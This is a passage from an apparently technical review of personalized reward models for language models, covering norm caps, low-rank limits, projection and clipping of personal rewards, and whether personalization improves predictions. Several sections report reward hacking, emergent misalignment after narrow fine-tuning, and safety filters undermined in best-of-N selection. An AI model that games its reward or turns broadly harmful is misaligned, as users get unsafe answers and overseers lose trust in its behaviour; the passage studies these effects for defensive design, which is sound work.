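The method has a separate soft limit, a penalty with strength 0.001 that pulls each user's distribution towards a mixture of the basis functions' distributions. The mixture has several centres, so a user can be close to one of them without being close to the average user. On PRISM, accuracy was 61.8% with this prior, 60.8% with no prior and 60.2% with a standard normal prior. The last two figures differ by no more than the variation between runs. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, the corresponding figures were 95.3%, 93.3% and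 91.7%, which suggests more clearly that pulling everyone towards one centre can be worse than having no prior. Raising the penalty's strength to 0.1 also reduced accuracy.

### The norm cap in P-ShareLoRA

Liu and colleagues' theory of P-ShareLoRA includes the hard limit described in the first section. Each user's adapter has a norm of at most B (a number, not the shared matrix B), and the reward's gradient with respect to the parameters has a length of at most L. Adaptation can then change a reward by at most L·B and a margin by at most 2·L·B. To limit the change in a margin to 0.8, B has to be at most 0.08 if L is 5 and at most 0.008 if L is 50.

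This turns a limit on parameters into a limit on rewards, but both numbers, B and L, are assumptions. Liu and colleagues need them to prove that enough data leads to good policies. The proof needs B and L to be finite, but no one has to calculate them for an actual language model. Liu and colleagues also assume that people's true reward functions satisfy the same limits.

The training procedure described for the experiments doesn't enforce the cap. It updates the two adapter matrices by gradient steps, without checking the norm or scaling the adapter back when it gets too large. The later stage trains policies with PPO-Clip, which limits how much each update benefits from changing a response's probability but doesn't limit the reward.

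The short training run restricts the adapters in practice. With 26,865 comparisons, batches of 128 and three passes through the data, P-ShareLoRA makes about 630 updates. In the version without a warm-up phase, the learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls steadily. Liu and colleagues used a variant of Adam, which typically moves an entry by no more than the learning rate at each update, so an entry in either matrix is unlikely to move much more than 0.016 in total. Each change is small, but each matrix has about 131,000 entries for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, and their effects can add up.

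A developer could enforce the cap by scaling an adapter down whenever its norm exceeds B. Bounding L is harder, because the assumption covers every possible text and every permitted setting of the parameters. The largest gradient measured on a sample of texts is only a lower bound on L, since a text outside the sample may have a larger one.

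## Does a low rank limit how far one user's reward can move?

A low rank limits the directions in which a user's reward can move, but not how far it can move along them. In Reward Basis Decomposition, for example, the rank restricts a user's personal direction Vδ_u to mixtures of the K basis directions in V. Multiplying the personal weights δ_u by ten multiplies every personal margin by ten, whether K is 1 or 50. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the norm of each adapter as well as its rank in their theory of P-ShareLoRA.

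### One direction, any size

Suppose the personal part has rank one and its only direction measures brevity. In the kettle and bleach examples, let the shorter response to each question score +1 on this direction and the longer one −1. The personal part multiplies these scores by the user's weight d.

| User weight d | Personal margin for the shorter response | Lead of the ten-step guide | Lead of the bleach warning |
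|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The user in the first section has a weight of 0.4, and their reward favours the short kettle answer but still favours the warning about bleach. With a weight of 4, the personal margin is ten times as large, and the dangerous answer scores 4 points higher than the warning. A negative weight reverses the personal part's preference, so that part favours the longer response every time.

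A rank of one does tie a user's margins together. Both leads fall by 2d, so this user can't get shorter kettle answers without some loss in the warning's lead. Adding basis functions weakens this link. With K functions, some set of weights produces any chosen personal margins on K comparisons, as long as the comparisons' lists of score differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A rank 5 personal part could therefore reverse five safety judgments by any amount.

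### Complete reversals

The personal part in Reward Basis Decomposition uses the same basis directions as the shared part. If the shared weights are w̄, personal weights of −2w̄ make a user's total weights −w̄, which reverses the shared ranking of every pair of responses. This can happen at any rank, but at rank one a full reversal is the only way the ranking can change.

Eldagla and colleagues found the 13 reversals at rank one in 1,000 fits, five for each of 200 Community Alignment users. In each reversal, the personal weight had to be larger than the shared weight and opposite in sign, and the ridge penalty didn't prevent this.

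The reversed users probably didn't have opposite tastes. Only reversals can change a choice at rank one, so they account for the full model's entire loss of 0.07 percentage points in held-out accuracy compared with the shared part alone. If every user counts equally, the shared part was right about 53% of the time for the reversed users, and reversing it lowered that to about 47%. This estimate is rough because the loss was no larger than its variation across seeds. The shared direction barely predicted these users' choices, so a few accidental choices in the training data may have been enough to push their weights below zero.

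So few reversals barely change average accuracy, but they could matter a great deal to the people affected. If a chatbot generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward, a user whose reward is reversed would get the response that the shared reward ranks last.

### What rank does to overfitting

Rank has a clearer effect on how much a model memorizes. Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition with the pretrained head on held-out Community Alignment choices:

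| Rank | Pretrained head | LoRe | Reward Basis Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 63.6% | about 67% |
| 5 to 20 (average) | 64.0% | 60.8% | 67.0% |

LoRe nearly matched the head at rank one, where it has no personal part, but fell behind it at higher ranks, where it may have memorized the training data. Eldagla and colleagues kept a fifth of the data (9,010 comparisons) for testing and another fifth for validation, which left about 27,000 comparisons for training. At rank one, LoRe has 4,096 trainable parameters, too few to memorize 27,000 choices. At rank 8 it has about 34,000, more than one per comparison, which would explain why its accuracy was 99.5% on training choices but 61% on held-out ones.

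Reward Basis Decomposition has about as many numbers at each rank but a much smaller gap, 72.5% against 67%. Eldagla and colleagues credit its ridge penalties, but the smaller gap may also come from stopping training when the validation loss levels off, which limits memorization too. Either way, a high rank did no visible damage once something else restrained the fit. Bose and colleagues choose LoRe's rank for its held-out accuracy and don't claim that it keeps users close together.

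Rank can still indirectly affect how large the rewards get. If the rank is high enough for the model to predict every training choice correctly, training can keep lowering a loss that has no size penalty by scaling up the rewards.

### When the allowed directions miss what matters

A rank limit protects a property when none of the allowed directions changes the scores that matter for it. In the linear model, this means VᵀΔ = 0 for every comparison developers want to protect, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The personal margin on those comparisons is then zero for any user weights, however large. This holds for any number of directions, so a personal part with 500 directions that don't affect safety scores is safer than one with a single direction that does.

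Training won't find such directions by itself, but developers can impose the condition by projection. Let p be a vector of length one that points from dangerous responses towards safe ones. Replacing V with

V′ = (I − ppᵀ)V

subtracts from each basis direction its component along p. A new user brings only new weights, so changing V once covers all future users as well. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same operation to whole reward models. It measures directions that encode a bias and removes them from the final embedding before the reward head computes a score. For personalization, developers would apply it to the personal part alone, so that the shared part could still reward safety.

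Suppose a user's personal direction is −0.3p + 0.4q, where q measures brevity and is at right angles to p. A safe response lies 10 units further along p than a dangerous one, but it is longer, so it lies 5 units lower along q. The personal margin of the safe response is −3 − 2 = −5. Projection removes the −3 but leaves the −2 that comes from brevity, and if the user's weights grow tenfold, that −2 becomes −20. Projection therefore stops what p measures from affecting the personal part, but it can't guarantee that safe responses score higher than dangerous ones, because the two also differ in other ways. Developers would have to remove the effect of those differences too, or limit the size of the personal part that remains.

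Projection also doesn't make the personal scores independent of safety scores across real responses, because qualities tend to occur together. On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues removed the pretrained head's component from the population direction, but the direction's scores still correlated with the head's. To remove a correlation, the personal direction has to be at right angles to Σp instead of p, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

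### Where projection fails

Developers have to measure p, and an error in the measurement leaves part of the effect in place. If the measured direction has a cosine of c with the true one, projection leaves a share 1 − c² of the effect of a personal part that lies along the true direction. The cosines between two language models' versions of the same concept vector suggest how large the error could be. The cosine for creativity, 0.95, would leave 10% of the effect, the average of 0.67 would leave 55%, and the cosine for repetition, −0.25, would leave 94%. Even 10% may be too much when nothing limits the weights, because a user weight ten times as large restores the original effect.

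Protecting more directions reduces this risk but leaves less room for personal taste. Eldagla and colleagues estimated that five of their quality concepts, including safety and values, span only about 1.5 independent directions. Removing the safety direction from the personal part would therefore also remove much of its freedom to adjust the other four. *SteerRM* (2026) reports a similar problem in reward models generally, where directly suppressing activations worsens performance because the same activations carry several kinds of information. *SafeAnchor* (2026) keeps LoRA updates away from measured safety directions in language models, but relaxes this constraint in layers that matter less for safety so that the model can still learn its new task.

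Projection also fails if no single direction represents the property. For example, a more detailed answer is often safer when the question is about medicine doses, but more dangerous when it is about making poison. If developers measure the safety direction by averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of question, the effect of detail cancels out. Projection then doesn't remove a user's preference for detail, and that preference raises the score of a detailed poison recipe.

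Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five language models and found none. In one experiment, they trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. They then removed the part of the weight changes that lay along the main directions of the models' earlier alignment or safety training. Both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. This makes it risky to assume that a reward model's final embedding contains a useful safety direction, though the experiment doesn't rule one out, because it concerns weights inside language models.

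For adapters inside a network, even a perfect measurement gives a guarantee about direction that holds only for small steps. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection to protect a language model's general abilities during safety training, but its condition preserves an ability only to first order, so larger steps can still change it. For example, if a safety score changes with the square of a parameter that starts at zero, its slope there is zero, and projection permits movement along that parameter. A step of 0.1 changes the score by 0.01, but a step of 1 changes it by 1.

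### Rank-one adapters in language models

A rank-one adapter inside a network also doesn't restrict rewards to one pattern, because later nonlinear layers can turn a change in one direction into different changes for different texts. The best evidence of how broad the effects can be comes from policies, the language models that write responses, rather than from reward models.

Training a language model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues produced this effect in 2025 with a single rank-one adapter. Rao and colleagues reproduced it by training such an adapter on risky financial advice in a model with 14 billion parameters, which then gave harmful answers to some harmless general questions. They multiplied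 the adapter's product BA by 256, whereas the usual LoRA convention gives a factor of 2 for the rank 32 adapter they also tried. The rank-one adapter had only one direction, but the large scaling factor amplified it.

Rao and colleagues also found that the behaviour was sensitive to superficial features of the data. After only 40 examples of good advice, the misaligned model seemed to recover and then to resist further bad training. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, though, and the resistance disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

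A lower rank can broaden the effect of training. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on code with hidden security flaws. The share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions was 10.4% with a rank-one adapter, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a very small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow coding habit separately, so training strengthens an existing direction for general bad behaviour that also produces insecure code. The pattern may not be general, since models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

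The same experiments show that protecting a single direction in a language model can have unpredictable results. When Drake and Eberstadt blocked the misalignment direction during training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose responses were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. But when they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from such a direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training overcompensated.

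It also matters which model the direction was measured in. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed a misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction measured in that model cut misaligned responses from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing one measured in a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. The two directions were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.02 depending on the layer. In a linear reward model, removing one of two such directions would hardly change the score along the other.

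## What does clipping the personal part guarantee?

Clipping limits the personal score itself. A developer picks a number c, then replaces any personal score above c with c and any score below −c with −c:

clip(δ) = max(−c, min(c, δ)).

In the last section, a user with a weight of 4 on brevity had personal scores of +4 and −4, which put the dangerous answer about bleach ahead of the warning. Clipping with c = 0.4 reduces these scores to +0.4 and −0.4, and the warning leads by 3.2. A weight of 40 would give the same result.

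A smooth alternative is c·tanh(δ/c). Tanh rises from −1 to 1 with a slope of 1 at zero, so small scores hardly change and large ones level off just below c. With c = 0.5, a personal score of 0.1 stays at about 0.10, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38, and a score of 5 becomes 0.50.

Clipping works with any architecture because it uses only the scores. If the personal part is inside the network, developers can clip the difference between the user's score and the baseline score, then add the clipped difference to the baseline score. Unlike a norm cap, clipping doesn't require them to know how strongly the score responds to the parameters.

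### Centring the scores before clipping

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt normally has no effect, but it does if the personal part is clipped afterwards. Suppose the personal part adds 5.4 to a short answer and 4.6 to a long one. Clipping at 0.5 turns both corrections into 0.5, which removes the user's preference for the short answer. If developers first subtract the average correction for the prompt, 5.0, the corrections become +0.4 and −0.4, and clipping doesn't change them. Developers can estimate this average from a few sampled responses.

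Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make the same point about ordinary rewards. The effect of every nonlinear transformation depends on the level of a prompt's scores, which people's choices don't determine. When they used zero as the reference level for every prompt, their transformation did worse than the raw reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, likewise got higher win rates from a tanh of centred rewards than from a tanh of raw ones.

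### How far a margin can move

Clipping each personal score to between −c and c means that the personal scores of two responses can differ by at most 2c. The personal part therefore can't reverse the ranking of two responses whose shared scores differ by more than 2c. With c = 0.5, for example, it can reverse a shared lead of 0.8 but not one of 1.2.

Clipping also gives a guarantee for best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot generates N responses and returns the one with the highest total reward. The returned response has a shared reward at most 2c below the highest shared reward among the N, since otherwise the response with the highest shared reward would have had a higher total. This guarantee doesn't depend on β or require training the policy.

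### How far a probability can move

Let π_0 be the best policy for the shared reward and π_u the best policy for the user's reward, both with the same reference model and the same β. By the policy formula in the first section,

π_u(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp(δ_u(x,y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(δ_u/β) over responses drawn from π_0. The exponential lies between exp(−c/β) and exp(c/β). So does Z, because it is an average of such exponentials. Dividing one by the other gives

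exp(−2c/β) ≤ π_u(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ≤ exp(2c/β).

A response comes close to the upper limit if it is rare and gets +c while almost all other responses get −c. The same factor limits the odds of any group of responses against all the others, so the limit also applies to the total probability of a dangerous answer, however it is worded. The table shows what the limit allows when c is 0.5 and the shared policy gives a response a probability of one in a million.

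| β | Largest factor | Highest probability the response can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The same clip is thus a tight limit at β = 1 but practically no limit at β = 0.05. Fu and colleagues used an even lower β of 0.005 in their main experiments. At that value, a clip of 0.5 would allow a factor of e^200.

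### Choosing c

The effect of c depends on β and the scale of the shared reward. The ratio of c to the shared margins determines which preferences a user can reverse, and the ratio of c to β determines how far probabilities can move. If a developer multiplies all rewards and β by ten, the best policy stays the same, but a clip left at 0.5 becomes ten times as strict.

Keeping the factor at or below F requires c to be at most (β/2)·ln F, which is about 0.115 when β is 0.1 and F is 10. The personal margin is then at most 0.23, too small to overcome the ten-step guide's lead of 0.3 on the kettle question. The user's taste can still raise the two-line answer's share from about 5% to 33% if the reference model gives the two answers equally often.

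A strict clip can leave users with responses they dislike. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. With β at 1, a reward margin of 1 raises the neutral response to only 23%, while a margin of 3 raises it to 69%. If the shared policy started with the same 90% and 10%, clipping at c = 0.5 would limit the personal part's margin to 1, so a user who strongly prefers the neutral response would get it at most 23% of the time.

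### Errors that clipping leaves in place

The margin guarantee protects only preferences where the shared part's margin is large, which may be fewer than developers expect. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted was right on 63.3% of held-out PRISM comparisons and 70.5% of those in Community Alignment. If its probabilities are accurate, it is right 73% of the time when its margin is 1. At least 42% of the PRISM comparisons and 11% of the Community Alignment ones must then have margins below 1, because otherwise it would be right more often. A personal part clipped at 0.5 could reverse any of these. Some may be matters of taste, but the personal part could also reverse the preference on a question about bleach if the shared part's margin there were small.

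Clipping also limits how far a user can correct the shared part's mistakes. If the shared reward puts a false answer 3 points ahead of a true one, a user who consistently chooses true answers can reduce that lead only to 2. The policy then magnifies the remaining error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the damage from an error in the reward depends on exp(error/β). With β at 0.1, an error of 2 in a response's favour multiplies that response's weight by 485 million. They also point out that a reward model can minimize the Bradley–Terry loss perfectly and still have arbitrarily large errors. Clipping limits how much the personal part can add to such errors, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the shared part.

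In recommendation systems, the shared part can be the source of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies language models trained on scores from a recommendation model, and traces the hacking to the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user. To fix this, the paper subtracts each item's average score over a sample of users, which removes the shared part and keeps the personal one. A second version also divides by the spread of the item's scores across users, which makes personal scores comparable in size but sets no maximum for them. For a chatbot, removing the shared part would also remove the safety judgments that part contains.

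The probability guarantee also holds only for exactly optimal policies, which real training doesn't produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward a policy could gain for a given divergence from its starting model, on one task about summaries and another about safe answers. Policies trained with PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms, gained far less than this at every divergence tested, even after a search for good settings. Best-of-N selection came close to the limit. A policy trained with PPO on a clipped reward may therefore give a dangerous response more than exp(2c/β) times its probability under the shared policy. Developers would have to measure this by sampling, which is difficult for rare responses. For best-of-N, the guarantee about the shared reward holds exactly, and no response becomes more than N times as likely as under the model that generates the candidates.

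### What happens to learning beyond the clip

A hard clip is flat beyond c, so changing a score there doesn't change the loss. If the personal scores of both responses in a comparison are beyond the clip, the comparison doesn't update that user's personal part. This matters when a user's tastes change. A user may have preferred short answers so consistently that the personal part scores short answers +1.5 and long ones −1.5. If c is 0.5 and the user starts choosing long answers, new comparisons between such answers can't correct these scores.

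With tanh, the training signal shrinks but doesn't vanish. The slope is 1 − tanh²(δ/c), which is 42% at δ = c, 7% at 2c and 1% at 3c, so the user in this example would learn at about a hundredth of the normal speed. A ridge penalty on the user's parameters helps with either version, because the clip doesn't weaken its pull towards zero. Developers can also apply the clip only when they use the reward, not during training. In that case, a hard clip makes personal scores of 0.6 and 2.0 equal, so the shared part alone determines which of the two responses ranks higher. Tanh keeps their order but reduces the difference to about 0.08.

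Clipping during joint training also changes the shared part. Suppose seven users always choose the longer of two summaries, three always choose the shorter, and all supply equally many comparisons. With c = 0.5, each user's margin can differ from the shared one by at most 1. The loss is lowest when the shared part favours the longer summary by about 0.58. The model then gives the seven an 83% chance of choosing the longer summary, but gives the three only a 60% chance of choosing the shorter one. Without a clip, the model could fit both groups equally well. Clipping therefore worsens predictions more for the minority, because the shared part moves towards the majority's preference and the minority's limited personal corrections have to offset that shift.

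The flat region can also be useful. Li and colleagues' model wrote empty summaries for simulated users who preferred short ones. If a clip gives a one-line summary and an empty one the same +0.5, the shared part determines which scores higher, and that is probably the one-line summary.

### Clipping the total reward instead

RLHF researchers more often limit the total reward, mainly to prevent reward hacking. This doesn't keep a user's reward close to the shared part. In the bleach example with a weight of 4, the dangerous answer has a total reward of 3 and the warning has −1. Clipping totals to between −3 and 3 changes neither, so the dangerous answer still scores 4 higher. Limiting the total does restrict how far the trained model can move from the reference model. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the divergence from the reference model is at most proportional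 to B/β.

A cap on the total can also erase differences between good responses. With a cap of 1.5, both kettle answers score 1.5, so the user's preference for the short one has no effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested such a cap on Reddit prompts, using two methods that steer a language model while it writes. With the first method, the cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as without steering. With the second, the average changed little, from 3.26 to 3.29. They also tested their own transformation, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that runs from 0 to B and is centred on a threshold they calculate for each prompt from ten sampled responses. It raised the average reward to 3.37 with the first method and 3.40 with the second.

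Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of an already good response. For helpfulness, they set r_ref so that about 85% of the starting model's responses score below it. The transformed reward can't rise above zero, so further improvements to a good response soon add very little reward. For example, one response might have a 99% chance of beating the reference and another a 99.9% chance. With β at 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. In their experiments, the transformation reduced shortcuts such as formatting every answer as a list.

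They also add up transformed rewards for separate qualities, so that a high score on one can't easily make up for a low score on another. A developer might try this with one reward for safety and another for personal taste. But the transformed reward has no lower limit, so a strong enough dislike can still outweigh safety. If the warning has a 99% chance of counting as safe and a 0.1% chance of suiting the user, and the dangerous answer has chances of 1% and 99%, the sum favours the dangerous answer by a factor of ten. Clipping the personal part on both sides limits how much a user's dislike can lower an answer's score.

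Fu and colleagues limit the reward on both sides by using σ(r − r_ref), which lies between 0 and 1. They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters by PPO and compared its answers with those of the model before PPO, with another language model as judge:

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% |
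| Log-sigmoid (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues) | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

A fixed ceiling of 5 on the reward reduced reward hacking in another of the paper's tests, so hard limits don't always fail. The clipped version probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose as the policy found higher-scoring responses. A clip on the personal part should therefore use a value of c that doesn't follow the scores during training. The sigmoid's advantage depended on the model, and was small for one that showed no clear reward hacking with the raw reward.

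Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that becomes unstable when rewards are very large. Clipping only the personal part doesn't provide this benefit, because the shared part can still grow. Developers could limit both parts, but they would have to choose c after transforming the shared part. For example, if the reference response has a reward of 0, the sigmoid turns the bleach scores of 3 and −1 into 0.95 and 0.27. This reduces the warning's lead from 4.0 to 0.68, so a personal part clipped at 0.5 could reverse it.

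### Limits in existing personalized designs

None of the personalized designs for language models described so far clips the personal part. Barreto and colleagues cap the logarithm in their training loss, but only to prove their bound on prediction error, and they set the cap so far out that it makes no practical difference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues analyze the method that writes a user's comparisons into a weight matrix. They prove a minimum size for the personal correction when a new response resembles one the user has judged. This shows that the user's choices have an effect, but it doesn't limit how large the correction can be.

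The closest design, *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), ranks retouched portraits by adding a reward for all users, a correction for a group with similar taste, and a personal term e_uᵀh, where e_u holds 128 numbers for the user and h is an embedding scaled to length one. The personal term can't exceed the length of e_u, so a cap on that length limits the term as a clip would, but without creating a flat region. In the earlier example from Reward Basis Decomposition, a personal direction of length 0.24 allowed a margin of almost 10 because the two embeddings were 40 apart. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so the same direction would allow a margin of at most 0.48.

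PALATE limits the length of e_u during fitting and also shrinks the result when a user has supplied few rankings. With 50 rankings per user, an unconstrained personal term lowered accuracy from 72.83% to 71.85%, while the constrained one raised it to 72.94%. The constrained version also started from a better initial estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length limit. The limit also doesn't cover the group correction, which depends on the user too.

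Cai and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a shared safety model that filters out unsafe responses however highly the personal reward scores them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how the choice of reward can undermine such a filter. They generated 256 responses to each of 714 prompts, mostly attempts to elicit harmful answers, then removed those that a safety model rejected and picked the remaining response with the highest reward. With one reward model, the share of selected responses that a second safety model judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both used the same filter and candidates, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the unsafe responses that had passed the filter.

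Wachi and colleagues use an alternative to best-of-N that clips the total reward and samples from the accepted responses, with a penalty for concentrating on a few of them. Their formula implies that no response can become more than 1 + (clip range)/β times as likely as it was among the accepted responses. For a range of 1 and a β of 0.1, this factor is 11, compared with 22,000 in the table above, although β weights a different kind of divergence here. If developers applied the same rule to a clipped personal part, with the shared policy as the starting point, a one-in-a-million response could reach at most 11 in a million. However, the rule can also reduce a response's probability to zero, and this could happen to the warning.

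## Does the personal part predict real people's choices better?

Limiting the personal part reduces accuracy only if that part correctly predicts choices that the shared part gets wrong. Several teams report that their personalized reward models predict people's choices better than other models. But in the most direct test, the personal part did not improve predictions on two large datasets. The paper reporting that test also describes a fault in the code behind one of the largest published gains.

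### Reported gains

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,286 PRISM participants, divided into two equal groups. They treated one group as new users, with about four training comparisons per person. Averaged over 20 random divisions, LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, while a single pooled reward on the same embeddings predicted 62.5%. The gap was smaller on Reddit summaries, at 66.5% against 63.7%, with 40 workers and 150 comparisons from each worker in the training group.

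Liu and colleagues had far more data per person, with 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active workers in the Reddit data. With Llama-3 8B, P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of the workers' held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. That method was probably also personalized, with users sharing the first 70% of the network's layers and having their own copies of the rest. If so, the 1.4-point lead is over another way of personalizing and doesn't measure what personalization adds. For most of the five workers, P-ShareLoRA also beat a single adapter shared by everyone. With 6,190 held-out comparisons, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so luck could account for part of the 1.4-point lead.

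Dong and colleagues found that models that share data between users did up to 6% better than separate models for each user. Both kinds of model are personalized, so this is evidence for having a shared part.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested responses instead of predictions. Human judges preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. But PReF picks its responses by best-of-N selection, and a good reward model without a personal part might also beat a default response by the same method.

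### The fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce LoRe's results with its released code, which put brackets around every rejected response. The held-out comparisons had the same brackets, so a model could do well on the test by learning only to detect them. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained head. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because those turns had no rejected response, and the code had used an empty pair of brackets instead.

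Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates this fault affected LoRe's published accuracies, but they don't list which ones. The 71.0% on PRISM is the most doubtful, because the corrected 59% matches the pretrained head's accuracy there. PRISM participants also often chose among several answers at once, which would explain why the code stored the rejected ones as a list. A Reddit comparison has only two summaries, so the Reddit figures may be sound.

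The fault doesn't fully explain the published result either. If brackets alone allow 98% accuracy, LoRe and the pooled reward, which used the same embeddings, should both have scored far above 71.0%. The results in the April 2025 paper may therefore come from somewhat different code or data than the release. Until someone reruns the experiment with corrected inputs, the 8.5-point gain on PRISM is poor evidence for personalization.

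### Setting the personal parts to zero

In Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues set every user's deviation to zero after training and tested the same model again with only its shared part. The two versions therefore differ only in the personal part. Comparing a personalized model with a separate pooled one can mislead, because those models may differ in other ways too.

On Community Alignment, accuracy with and without the personal parts differed by 0.07 percentage points, or about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. The standard deviation across ranks and random seeds was 0.19 percentage points. The full model beat the pretrained head by 3.0 percentage points, and all of that gain came from the shared part.

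Eldagla and colleagues repeated the test at nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16, in case the ridge penalty had made the personal parts too small to help. The difference stayed within the noise at every strength. With no penalty, it was 0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024. Training stops when the validation loss levels off, which may have kept even the unpenalized personal parts small. They also found no gain for the users with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

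The personal part should work well for new users, since only a few weights have to be fitted to their comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 users, then fitted only a deviation for each of 60 others.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part alone | With a fitted personal part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
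| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Predictions were worse with the personal part in all four comparisons, but each drop is about as large as its variation across three seeds, so the table doesn't establish that fitting a personal part does harm. The shared part did 2.9 points better than the pretrained head on these users, although its training data included none of their choices.

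All of these tests used Community Alignment. The evidence for PRISM comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who predicted each person's held-out choices with that person's own direction, then with the direction of another person picked at random. If the directions captured anything specific to each person, people's own directions would predict better. The difference was approximately zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

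### Tests with planted preferences

If the method finds no personal tastes, the data could contain none or the method could be unable to detect them. To tell which, Eldagla and colleagues ran the method on data in which they had planted tastes.

One test used the 60 synthetic users with known likes and dislikes. The pretrained head predicted 48% of their held-out choices and a single shared direction predicted 52%, both close to guessing. Each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, users' own directions were 40 points more accurate than other users' directions. The method was worse at telling users apart, since about half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's true direction than to that of the user they were fitted to.

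The other test used PRISM's real responses. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing preference along it, and added an artificial one that pointed one way for half the users and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 comparisons per user, adding the artificial preference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Individual directions predicted 88% of choices, while a single global direction predicted 57%. The method assigned 99% of users to the correct half. Results were similar whether the direction was random or represented a quality such as confidence or fluency.

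These tests show that the method finds very strong tastes, even with as little data per person as PRISM offers. The weakest planted taste was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If variation is spread evenly across the 4,096 dimensions, a random direction normally accounts for about 1/64 of the length of such a difference, so this signal was roughly 32 times the usual size. The synthetic users were also unusually decisive, because Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Real tastes could be much weaker, and the method could miss them.

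### Comparisons with pooled models

Other researchers have also found pooled models hard to beat. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained several personalized designs under the same conditions, using small language models with rank 8 adapters so that the embeddings could change during training. On PRISM, with 1,232 training users and 139 new ones, an ordinary pooled reward model reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for PReF, 70.7% for PAL, 68.4% for variational preference learning and 66.0% for LoRe.

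The order reversed on Reddit summaries, where the pooled model predicted 73.7% of choices, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%. Rezk and colleagues describe users' preferences in this version of the data as a simple choice between two styles. The ten training users supplied about 2,100 comparisons each and the 31 new users had 100 each, compared with about 22 and 15 on PRISM. Personalization therefore succeeded where people disagreed in a simple way and had supplied plenty of data, although even there PReF reached only 65.3%, below the pooled model.

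| Data | Personalized model | Model it was compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Bose and colleagues; doubtful) | LoRe, 71.0% | Pooled, 62.5% | +8.5 |
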